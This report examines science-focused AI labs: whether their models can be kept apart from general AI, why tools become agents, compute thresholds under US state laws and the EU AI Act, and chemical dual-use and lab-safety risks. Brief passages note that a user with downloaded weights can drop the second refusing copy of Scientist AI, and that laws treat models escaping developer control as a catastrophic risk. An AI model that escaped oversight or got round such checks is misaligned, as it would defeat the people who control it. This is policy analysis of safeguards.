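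Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questioned the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with goals, and described a large collection of AI services instead. A service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources and time, according to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*. Measuring the purity of one sample would qualify, but advancing chemistry indefinitely would not. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler as calling agents "a class of service-providing products", which developers can build but don't need for progress.

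Drexler doesn't expect specialised AI to stay separate from general AI. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he said that specialised AI services would together be "a general kind of artificial intelligence". These services could include AI research itself. On his account, a lab that builds AI for one field supplies part of a general system.

| System | Aguirre | Bengio and colleagues | Drexler |
|---|---|---|---|
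| Predictor of crystal energies | Permitted | Low risk | A typical service |
| General model that answers questions but can't act | Permitted, with care | Their main proposal, if it has no goals | A service |
| Agent that runs a laboratory in one field | Permitted, with strong controls | Possibly safe, if its abilities and actions are limited | A service, if each job is bounded |
| Highly capable general agent | Prohibited | Opposed, but with safeguards if society builds it anyway | Possible, but unnecessary |

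None of the three therefore divides AI into scientific and non-scientific systems. Bengio and colleagues could accept a model that knows law, software and chemistry, but an autonomous agent that knows only chemistry would need extra safeguards.

### Which systems are separable

Narrow predictors are the easiest to keep separate from general AI. A network that takes atomic positions and outputs an energy can't write a phishing email. A general agent can use it as a tool, but the general ability comes from the agent. FLARE, CERN's planned model of particle collisions, is probably also easy to separate, despite its size.

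Scientific language models are much harder to separate from general AI. Neon's ability to read papers and write code comes from its base model. Further training doesn't reliably remove these abilities, and Feynman-0 Flash, a model trained on physics research, scored no lower than its base model on general agentic tasks. A domain lab also has little reason to remove them, because its agents need language and programming to search the literature and run simulations. A general model working as a scientific agent is even harder to separate, because only its instructions and tools limit it to science, and a user can change both.

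Even the first version of Scientist AI would depend on general AI, because Bengio and colleagues plan to start by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to propose explanations and estimate risks. In the long term, they plan to train a new system from scratch, which would avoid copying human goals from text. But researchers have so far tried the methods for training such a system only on theories within particular fields, using networks much smaller than frontier models.

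Aguirre's proposal is more practical in this respect, because it doesn't require developers to give up general models. Domain labs could keep building on existing ones while governments stopped general agents from becoming much more capable. But a company like Periodic would lose the regular supply of better base models it relies on. Aguirre also wrote in 2025 that tools comparable to the best systems of the time were "probably manageable". The general models of late 2026 are far stronger, so his judgement may not apply to a laboratory agent built on one of them.

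### Why useful tools become agents

The main objection to these proposals is that people will turn a useful tool into an agent. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons for expecting this, one about money and one about learning.

The economic reason is that human approval takes time. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can't make the process more than twice as fast, so a company that removes the person can overtake one that doesn't.

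The strength of this pressure depends on how fast the work is. Suppose a simulation takes one minute and a scientist needs ten minutes to approve the next one. Removing the scientist makes the process 11 times faster. But the 21-hour heating cycles at Berkeley's newest robotic laboratory allow at most 417 rounds a year. A scientist who approved one round every morning would reduce that to 365, a loss of only 12%. Approving rounds only on weekdays would reduce it to about 260. Human approval therefore slows work fairly little at the furnace, where the software acts on the physical world, but slows simulation a great deal.

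Branwen's second reason is that agents can learn better than tools because they can choose their own data. A statistical experiment that adapts to earlier results can gain 50% or more over one that divides its effort evenly. Periodic makes a similar argument for autonomous laboratories. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. That argument is sound for the best possible performance, but it doesn't show that the advantage is large or worth the difficulty of controlling the agent.

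*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, goes further, arguing that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more "driven", whether or not developers want this. It adds that companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them.

One reply is that choosing data doesn't require general agency. GNoME selected promising crystals, checked them with DFT and trained on the results. That is a simple form of acting to learn, but the system could only request more calculations. In the same way, a domain lab could gain much of the learning advantage Branwen describes by letting software choose recipes that use only approved ingredients and temperatures.

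Developers can also limit the actions available to a more general agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a narrow agent might safely operate a drug-discovery robot if it could act only through that robot, and that Scientist AI could check the agent's proposed actions. Aguirre wants autonomous systems to come with a calculated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical industries.

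These limits work only while someone enforces them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, then have other software carry out the answers. They propose that a second copy of the system refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has downloaded the model's parameters can leave out the second copy. For this reason, Aguirre supports strong restrictions on releasing powerful models. When a domain lab builds on a model that anyone can download, restricting the specialised version protects its scientific knowledge but not its general ability, which is already public.

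### People who move between labs

Like Periodic's founders, other researchers left general labs for the company. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that more than 20 researchers had left OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI projects to join Periodic, including Rishabh Agarwal from Meta.

Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer before he started its science unit. He announced he was leaving in April 2026, shortly after his team released GPT-Rosalind. *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* (Sunil, 2026) quotes his prediction that faster science will be among the best results of "our push to AGI", so he evidently doesn't see science as an alternative to general AI. His company, Warp Sciences, has about 20 employees, and one of his co-founders, Manohar Paluri, came from Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Stanciuc reports that Warp's chemists will wear cameras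 and pressure-sensing gloves to record training data.

Others have followed. Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, reports that Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was in talks in July to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery company that had no name or product.

The most senior departures were from Google, where Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, Dean and Vinyals both described themselves online as co-leads of Gemini, and they left on the day Google named the executive who would build Gemini 4. Discovery Loop is hard to classify as science AI or general AI because it aims to solve problems in machine learning as well as science and engineering. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, says that its agents have already run more than 5,000 "automated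 improvement loops" on the company's own models, infrastructure and other problems. If this work succeeds, it will contribute to general AI even if the company never discovers a material.

Scientific expertise has also moved into general labs. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Anthropic paid roughly $50 million per employee for Coefficient Bio, which suggests it wanted the team at least as much as any product.

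Ekin Doğuş Çubuk's career shows how much a scientist can contribute to general AI methods. He studied materials physics before joining Google, where he led the development of AutoAugment, a way to vary training images automatically. Developers of image-recognition systems adopted it widely. But Çubuk was working at a general lab, so his example doesn't show that a domain lab would pass such a method on.

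### One training recipe for text, molecules and crystals

Methods can move between fields without researchers changing jobs. Q Labs, an AI research group, took techniques for training on a small amount of text and applied them to molecules, DNA and crystals. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, report that the same approach worked in all three fields with only small adjustments. Standard training methods needed up to 56 times as much unique data to match its results for molecules, and up to 24 times as much for DNA and crystals.

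The recipe tackles a common problem with small datasets. A model that sees the same examples many times begins to memorise them. Q Labs reduces this in several ways:

- **Snapshots:** It divides training into 64 cycles and saves a copy of the model after each. The final prediction is the average of the copies' probabilities.
- **Loops:** It runs the data through some layers of the network two or three times. This adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the data. The crystal model has 113 million parameters but does about as much computation per token as a model with 300 million.
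- **Learning from earlier copies:** During each cycle, the model also learns to match the predictions of the previous snapshot.
- **Noise:** After each snapshot, small random changes to the parameters push the next cycle towards a different solution.

In one test on molecules, repeating the data gave an average −log p of 0.6095. Individual snapshots levelled off at about 0.600, and averaging all 64 lowered the figure to 0.5935, so the averaging provided about 40% of the improvement. Averaging also takes more computation, because all 64 snapshots have to process every new input unless the developer trains one model to imitate them.

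A 24-fold gain like this could matter a great deal to domain labs. If it applied to laboratory problems, A-Lab would need three and a half years instead of 84 to match ether0's training set. But Satheesh and colleagues trained fairly small models to predict the next token in clean files, and they didn't test noisy measurements or reinforcement learning.

This result is good evidence that training methods are hard to confine to one field, although it only shows them moving from text to science. If a science lab improved these methods to cope with scarce data, a general lab running short of good text could probably use the improvement too.

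Older methods have moved from science to general AI. Many image generators rely on diffusion, in which a network learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced it in 2015, drawing on the physics of systems out of equilibrium. In 2017, Google researchers working on quantum chemistry developed a general description of networks that pass messages between connected points, such as the atoms in a molecule. Developers now use such networks for many problems outside chemistry. But these ideas came from academic science and a general lab. No clear public example exists of a general lab adopting a training method that Periodic or Lila developed first, although both companies are young and publish little about their methods.

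### Model weights, data and money

Downloadable models have mostly helped developers of science models, such as ether0 and Feynman-0 Flash. But after building ether0 on a Mistral model, FutureHouse released ether0's parameters, so anyone, including Mistral, could study what the chemistry training had changed.

Data moves less freely. General labs can use public collections such as Open Molecules 2025, but Periodic's and Lila's experimental records are private. Sunil cites a TechCrunch report that Weil had pitched Warp as a way to gather scientific data for AI models, which could mean selling it to general labs. But so far Warp has described the data as training material for its own models. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has personally invested in Warp, but that doesn't give OpenAI access to the data.

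Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion in its first round, and its investors include Alphabet, Google's parent company. 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4* (in Chinese) reports that Alphabet is also providing cloud computing. Google has lost four senior researchers but kept a financial interest in their work, and some of the money Discovery Loop spends on computing will probably return to Google.

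### Whether domain labs add to general progress or divert it

Domain labs might slow general AI by using staff, money and chips that would otherwise go to general labs. This hypothesis is plausible for staff but weak for money and chips, at least so far.

Six domain labs have raised a combined $1.6 billion or so in confirmed funding, and adding Discovery Loop brings the total to about $2.8 billion. That is 7% of the $40 billion round that OpenAI announced in March 2025. Some of the money raised by these labs would probably not have gone to general labs anyway, because investors such as Flagship Pioneering specialise in biotechnology. The difference in chips is even larger. Neon's final training used about 1% as many chips at its peak as GPT-6 Astra.

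A few exceptional people could matter more than either. Suppose a researcher moves from a general lab to a domain lab and does equally valuable work there. The move speeds up general AI only if the share of the new work's value that eventually reaches general AI is greater than the share of the lost work that colleagues and new hires at the general lab fail to make up. If they make up 80% of the loss, more than 20% of the new work's value has to reach general AI. That seems unlikely for a chemist's private data on furnace recipes, but quite possible for Discovery Loop, which works directly on machine learning.

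Dean says his 43-person team is at least ten times as productive per person as other teams the founders have seen. If that were even half true, Discovery Loop would probably add much more to general AI than Google lost. But Dean doesn't explain how the company measured productivity, and the company is only a few months old.

Google's results don't settle the question either. Google released Gemini 4 within four months of the departures, so losing two of Gemini's leaders didn't stop the project, but much of the work was probably complete by August. A delay would have been equally hard to interpret because, according to 华尔街见闻, Google had already fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. The generation after Gemini 4 will be a better test, particularly if outsiders can compare teams that lost senior people with similar teams that didn't.

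The effect on general AI also depends on what the founders would have done otherwise. Joining Periodic takes a researcher away from general AI if they would have moved from Google to OpenAI, but not if they would have retired or returned to a university. Interviews with people who received offers from both kinds of lab would help to separate these cases, as would records of how many researchers later return to a general lab and what they work on there.

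The most useful evidence on data and methods would come from a general lab's own experiments. If Anthropic or OpenAI bought laboratory records, trained a general model with and without them, and then bought more, that would be strong evidence that domain labs contribute to general AI. Repeated purchases would be more convincing than one acquisition, which a company might make only to enter the drug business. Investors' records could show whether funds that backed domain labs cut their spending on general labs. If Nvidia can't increase chip production, each chip a domain lab buys leaves one fewer for other developers. If extra orders lead to extra production, domain labs may eventually help make computing cheaper for everyone.

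## Which AI laws reach a lab that builds science models

Periodic Labs almost certainly falls outside the three US state laws on frontier AI, because training Neon took too little compute. The EU's AI Act has much lower thresholds, and Periodic could easily have duties under it if it offers Neon to European customers. Narrow predictors such as GNoME fall outside all four laws, whatever their size, because they aren't general enough.

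### Three state laws with the same threshold

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. New York adopted the same definitions when it rewrote its RAISE Act through *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois also uses them in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

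All three laws mainly address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

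A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| **All frontier developers** | | | |
| Basic public report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
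| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Large frontier developers only** | | | |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | No |

A domain lab with revenue of $50 million that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would still have to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents. But the fines in the California and New York laws, which are up to $1 million for a first violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A California State Assembly analysis lists the lighter reporting duties for smaller companies among lawmakers' changes to the bill.

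Affiliates are companies under common control, so a minority investment by Nvidia wouldn't add Nvidia's revenue to Periodic's. If Amazon bought Lila Sciences outright, Amazon's revenue would be added to Lila's, but Lila would still have no duties until it passed the compute threshold.

### Neon's training compute

Neon's total training compute isn't public, so an estimate has to start from the peak of 1,300 H200 chips that 网易 reported. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating compute from hardware:

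C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the fraction of that speed the developer achieves. Assume that an H200 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, the same as the older H100, and that Periodic achieved 40% of that. In 30 days, the chips would perform

1,300 × 2.59 million × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

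At that rate, Periodic would reach 10²⁵ in about seven and a half months and 10²⁶ in a little over six years. It announced Neon 16 months after its founding. Even if all 1,300 chips had run at their full 16-bit speed for those 16 months, the total would be about 5.3 × 10²⁵, roughly half of the state threshold.

The 40% figure is uncertain. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts one token at a time. But an H200 can do about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision, and the Commission counts operations equally at any precision.

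The base model is another unknown. If it was Kimi K2, which is about the right size, its training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. That estimate is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

| Time at peak scale | Periodic's own compute | Total with Kimi K2 as the base |
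|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 months | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 months | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 months | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

A different base model could change these totals a lot. A trillion-parameter model that used every parameter for every token would need about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train on the same amount of text, which is close to the state threshold.

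### Whose compute the states count

If a general lab trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a domain lab then trained it further on furnace records, the result would be a frontier model, because the state laws count the operations from the original run and later training together. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the Californian threshold as cumulative.

The domain lab would probably not be a frontier developer, though. In California and New York, that term applies only to a person who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. A month of computing at Neon's scale is about 1% of that. The Illinois definition refers to someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. A lawyer could argue that this includes computing done by the general lab, though it is more natural to read it as requiring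 the domain lab to have used that much itself. No court has had to decide, because the Illinois law isn't in effect yet.

In New York, companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That would exclude a lab that only runs someone else's model in its own harness.

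New York's original text would also have covered models trained on a larger model's outputs to gain similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. At Neon's scale of 1,300 chips and an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, computing costs about $2.8 million a month, so two months of such training would have passed that limit. But the original law applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, which would take about three years at that scale.

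A richer domain lab could pass 10²⁶ without a technical breakthrough by training on about 16,000 H200s for six months. At the same price, this would cost roughly $210 million, which a company that can raise funding rounds of several hundred million dollars could afford. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

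### The EU's test for a general model

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's rough test is whether the model was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and a model can meet this test without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting it.

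This test clearly excludes some very large science models. One of the Commission's examples is a model of weather or physical systems that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can't generate text. CERN's planned FLARE model would be "about as complex as GPT-3". If that means 175 billion parameters, training it on 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens would take roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations. The upper figure slightly exceeds the threshold at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But a model that only represents particle collisions isn't general-purpose, so that threshold doesn't apply to it.

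Neon is much closer to counting as a general-purpose model. It can write text, and with K2 as its base, its total training compute would be far more than 10²³ operations. Periodic could argue that Neon is competent only at a narrow set of tasks, like the speech-transcription model that the Commission gives as an exception. That argument would be hard to win if Neon has kept most of its base model's abilities in coding and general knowledge.

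Periodic could more easily argue that the state laws don't cover Neon, because one of their conditions is that the developer *designed* the model for generality. Periodic could say that it designed Neon for materials science, whatever else Neon can do. Neon could therefore be general enough to fall under the EU's law but too specialised to fall under California's.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

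The EU's duties fall on a model's provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the European market. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold for a significant change is using more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For Kimi K2, a third of the original training compute is about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations, which 1,300 H200s would exceed in about 22 days. If the base model had taken 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, Periodic could train on the same chips for almost two years before reaching a third. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the rule will not affect most companies that fine-tune models. That is probably true of a firm that spends a weekend training a chatbot on its product manuals, but domain labs often do months of further training.

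If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. Periodic's chips would reach the higher threshold in two and a half months and the lower one in 18 hours. A lab that builds on a small, poorly documented model can therefore become a provider much sooner than one that builds on a frontier model.

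A provider has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For someone who only modified the model, these duties apply only to the modification. The training summary may be the most sensitive requirement for a science lab that keeps its experimental records private.

A lab that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties, but it still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The licence must also allow commercial use, so academic groups that restrict a model to research use don't qualify, though they may qualify for a separate research exclusion.

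### The systemic-risk threshold

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The Commission includes the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer starts from. With K2 as the base, Neon would exceed the threshold after a little over five months at peak scale, compared with seven and a half months if only Periodic's own training counted.

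Periodic would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission set August 2, 2026 as the date it would start enforcing providers' duties with fines.

A provider can argue that its model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones. Periodic would have a good case, because Neon's published lead is on one kind of analysis. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would have to show that the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. One of the Act's criteria is reach, and the Act presumes high impact when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A materials company with a few dozen industrial customers would be far below that threshold.

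Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could keep a capable science model below the threshold because the Commission doesn't count the compute that trained the stronger model. It does count the compute used to generate private training data, including answers that the developer throws away.

### Research and defence exclusions

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a university builds and uses only to predict crystal structures for its own research would clearly qualify.

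Periodic's position is less clear. The Act doesn't limit the exclusion to universities or non-profits, so a company could argue that searching for a superconductor is scientific research even if it hopes to sell the result. This argument is fairly strong for a model used only in the company's own laboratory, but much weaker once customers pay to use it, because the model then has a commercial purpose too.

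Article 2(8) also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But in the Commission's view, a company can put a model on the market even if it never releases the model, by using it for internal work that is essential to a product or service for others. If Periodic analysed a German chipmaker's powders with Neon and sent back only the results, it might still have provider duties.

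The defence exclusion in Article 2(3) applies to AI systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. Midha lists heat shields among the materials Periodic wants to discover. A missile maker and a civilian satellite company could both want one, and an AI system that served both would fall outside the exclusion. Article 2(3) also refers only to AI systems, whereas Article 2(6) refers to models too, so the defence exclusion protects the provider of a general-purpose model less than it might seem to.

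New York's law exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a public computing consortium. California's law has no general research exemption, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. None of these provisions would exempt a private domain lab just because it does science.

### Lower thresholds for scientific data

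California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require new laws. One way to cover such models is to set a lower compute threshold for those trained on particular kinds of data.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, released in 2024, used about 10²⁴ operations, which was ten times the biological threshold but only a hundredth of the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

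A threshold of 10²³ operations for training on chemical and materials data would apply to a model on Neon's scale after about 54 hours. The best argument for such a reporting rule is that a government can't assess models it has never heard of, and filing a report is little work for a company that can afford 1,300 H200s.

The word "primarily" would be a problem, though. Suppose a lab starts with a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens of general text and adds 500 billion tokens of chemistry. The rule would not cover this model, because only about 3% of its training data is chemistry. A rule that counted only the latest round of training would cover it, but would also cover a model trained only to read diffraction patterns. Lawmakers would have to specify the dangerous data much more narrowly than "chemistry".

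Compute is also a poor guide to danger in narrow systems. A small network that predicts one hazardous property may take far fewer than 10²³ operations to train, while a huge model of particle collisions may be harmless. A threshold low enough to cover the small network would also cover thousands of ordinary academic projects.

### Tests of capability

Regulators could instead apply duties to any model that tests show to have dangerous abilities, however its developer trained it. A small specialist model and a large general one would then face the same duties if they gave a user the same help. This approach would also keep working as training became more efficient, whereas better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so a dangerous model can fall below a fixed compute threshold.

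However, a developer can't know before training whether its model will pass such a test, while it can estimate compute in advance. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to SB 53's definitions, starting by January 1, 2027, it has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify who it applies to.

A model's score also depends heavily on its harness, as Periodic's X-ray tests showed. A test with the wrong harness could badly underestimate a science model's abilities, and a regulator would need specialists to build a good harness for each field. It therefore makes more sense for a moderately low compute threshold to trigger a test than to trigger every duty at once.

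### Duties on whoever supplies the base model

A few companies supply the base models for many domain labs, so regulating these suppliers would be simpler than tracking every lab. The EU already does this partly, by requiring providers to tell companies that build on their models what the models can do and where their limits are. A supplier that trains a customer's version of a model on its own servers could also check the training data or test the resulting model.

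This works badly for downloadable models. Moonshot can't see who has downloaded K2 or what they have trained it to do. A supplier also can't test its base model for knowledge that a domain lab adds later from private experiments. Holding suppliers liable for every later modification might stop them from releasing open models, which would hurt academic scientists as well as companies like Periodic.

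Supplier duties are most useful for the general abilities a domain lab inherits, such as writing code or operating equipment. The domain lab is better placed to test the abilities it has added. The EU's one-third rule follows this division only roughly, because a short round of training on the right data could add a dangerous ability with far less than a third of the original compute.

### How slowdown proposals would treat domain labs

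The main slowdown proposals from inside the AI industry are about general labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes legislation that would require frontier labs to assess risks and accept outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

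This would probably have little direct effect on a materials company. The waiting period concerns AI research, so it needn't stop a chemist from using the stronger model to plan a synthesis. Discovery Loop is a harder case because its agents work on the company's own AI models as well as on science. If the law applied only above a high compute threshold, Discovery Loop could continue automated AI research while larger rivals waited.

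*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Whether a rule based on that phrase applied to a lab would depend on whether the lab's AI was improving AI. Such a rule might restrict a domain lab that automated its model training, but it would leave the lab free to automate its furnaces.

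How much a compute cap would restrict domain labs depends on where it is set. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* suggests a training cap of 10²⁷ operations, which Neon's 1,300 H200s would take about 62 years to reach. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³. Neon's chips would pass the training limit in about 22 days and the post-training limit in a little over two days. The treaty would also prohibit training a model as large as K2, so domain labs would get no new base models of that size.

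The draft treaty lets its governing body approve exceptions for fields it considers safe, and gives medical technology and self-driving vehicles as examples. Whether Neon could get one would depend on what "narrow" means. If it refers to a model's purpose, Neon has a reasonable claim, but any developer could train a general model and call it a scientific instrument. If it refers to a model's abilities, GNoME easily qualifies and Neon probably doesn't. A test of abilities is harder to administer, but of the two, only that test would stop a company from building general AI under a scientific label.

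### China's draft export controls

China's rules could affect domain labs by limiting the supply of base models. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A Western lab that had built on K2 could therefore keep using it. Access to future Chinese base models is less certain, since a developer might decide that even a simplified licence takes too much effort.

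The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese materials company could let a German customer use a restricted model online, but might need a licence to install it on the customer's servers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

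## Chemical hazards, automated laboratories and government partners

A model that predicts useful properties of chemicals can also predict harmful ones, and an automated laboratory could help someone make a harmful chemical. Labs that build general AI models publish policies and test results on chemical risks, but web searches in December 2026 turned up nothing comparable from Periodic Labs or Lila Sciences. The US government is opening more of its scientific data to AI developers and plans to release a large science model that anyone can download.

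### Dual use in chemistry

Drug developers predict toxicity to discard dangerous molecules early, but the same predictions could help someone who wanted a dangerous molecule. Technology with both kinds of use is called dual-use. The best-known warning came in 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a commercial drug-discovery model could generate tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. Any of these molecules may be unstable, very hard to make or less toxic than predicted.

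The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, asked a group of experts for a report on AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. Some companies offer tools for planning chemical syntheses with little or no check on who uses them. The experts suggest that vendors verify users' identities and purposes, block requests for prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. They also want the OPCW to use such models itself to identify new chemicals of concern before anyone misuses them.

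General AI labs also treat chemistry as a risk. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists predicting chemical reactions among the abilities that both speed up science and could help someone create a biological weapon. Meta tested one of its 2026 models without safeguards and could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". That rating applies to a chat interface inside Meta's product, so it would not cover the same model operating a laboratory.

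Domain labs vary widely in how much they add to this risk. Periodic's first laboratory makes inorganic powders, which have little in common with the toxic molecules used in chemical weapons, so training a model on its furnace runs probably adds little to the danger the base model already poses. Lila works on life sciences and chemistry as well as materials, so it has more hazards to test for.

### From advice to a finished sample

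A person who gets good advice from a model still has a lot of practical work to do. OpenAI calls physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, though not an absolute one, but a model that can order experiments weakens that barrier.

| What the model does | What a malicious user would still need | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts properties | A way to make the substance | The model's developer |
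| Advises on laboratory work | Materials, equipment and practical skill | The developer and chemical suppliers |
| Orders work from an outside laboratory | An account that the laboratory accepts | The developer and the laboratory |
| Runs its developer's own laboratory | Access to the company's systems | The domain lab |

Cloud laboratories already sell the kind of access described in the third row. Customers send instructions over the internet, and the provider's machines carry out the work. The OPCW report cites a 2025 RAND paper that identified 15 organisations running such laboratories. Authorities have traditionally looked for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, but a cloud laboratory's customer may buy neither, so the provider's own checks matter much more.

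Screening software can't do all of this checking. Suppose a cloud laboratory receives a million requests, of which ten are harmful. If its software flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, it will flag nine or ten harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. A laboratory running a million experiments could afford that. Keeping the reviewer attentive would be harder, because only about one flagged request in a thousand would be harmful, and a bored reviewer may start approving everything. Knowing who the customer is and what they normally work on would help the reviewer a great deal.

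A domain lab with its own robots trains the model, runs the laboratory and decides which experiments are acceptable, so no supplier or outside laboratory sees individual requests. Good records and occasional outside audits are therefore more valuable for such a lab than for a company that buys its experiments from someone else.

### When a model runs the equipment

Accidents are a more ordinary danger. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, warns that a command can be valid for the software and still be physically unsafe. For example, if a furnace can safely reach 1,200 °C and an agent sets it to 900 °C, a temperature limit would allow the command. But if the sample is in a sealed container, heating the air inside from 20 °C to 900 °C raises its pressure about fourfold (1,173 K / 293 K), and any gas the sample gives off raises it further. The safety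 check has to account for the container and the sample as well as the temperature.

Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* (August 2026) describes a shared specification for connecting AI agents to laboratory equipment. Each device gets a driver, software that translates commands such as "set temperature" for that machine. Users describe the device in ordinary language, and the driver produces a reference file that lists what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Putting limits in the driver is better than relying on the agent to remember them, but if a user forgets to mention a hazard, the file may omit it.

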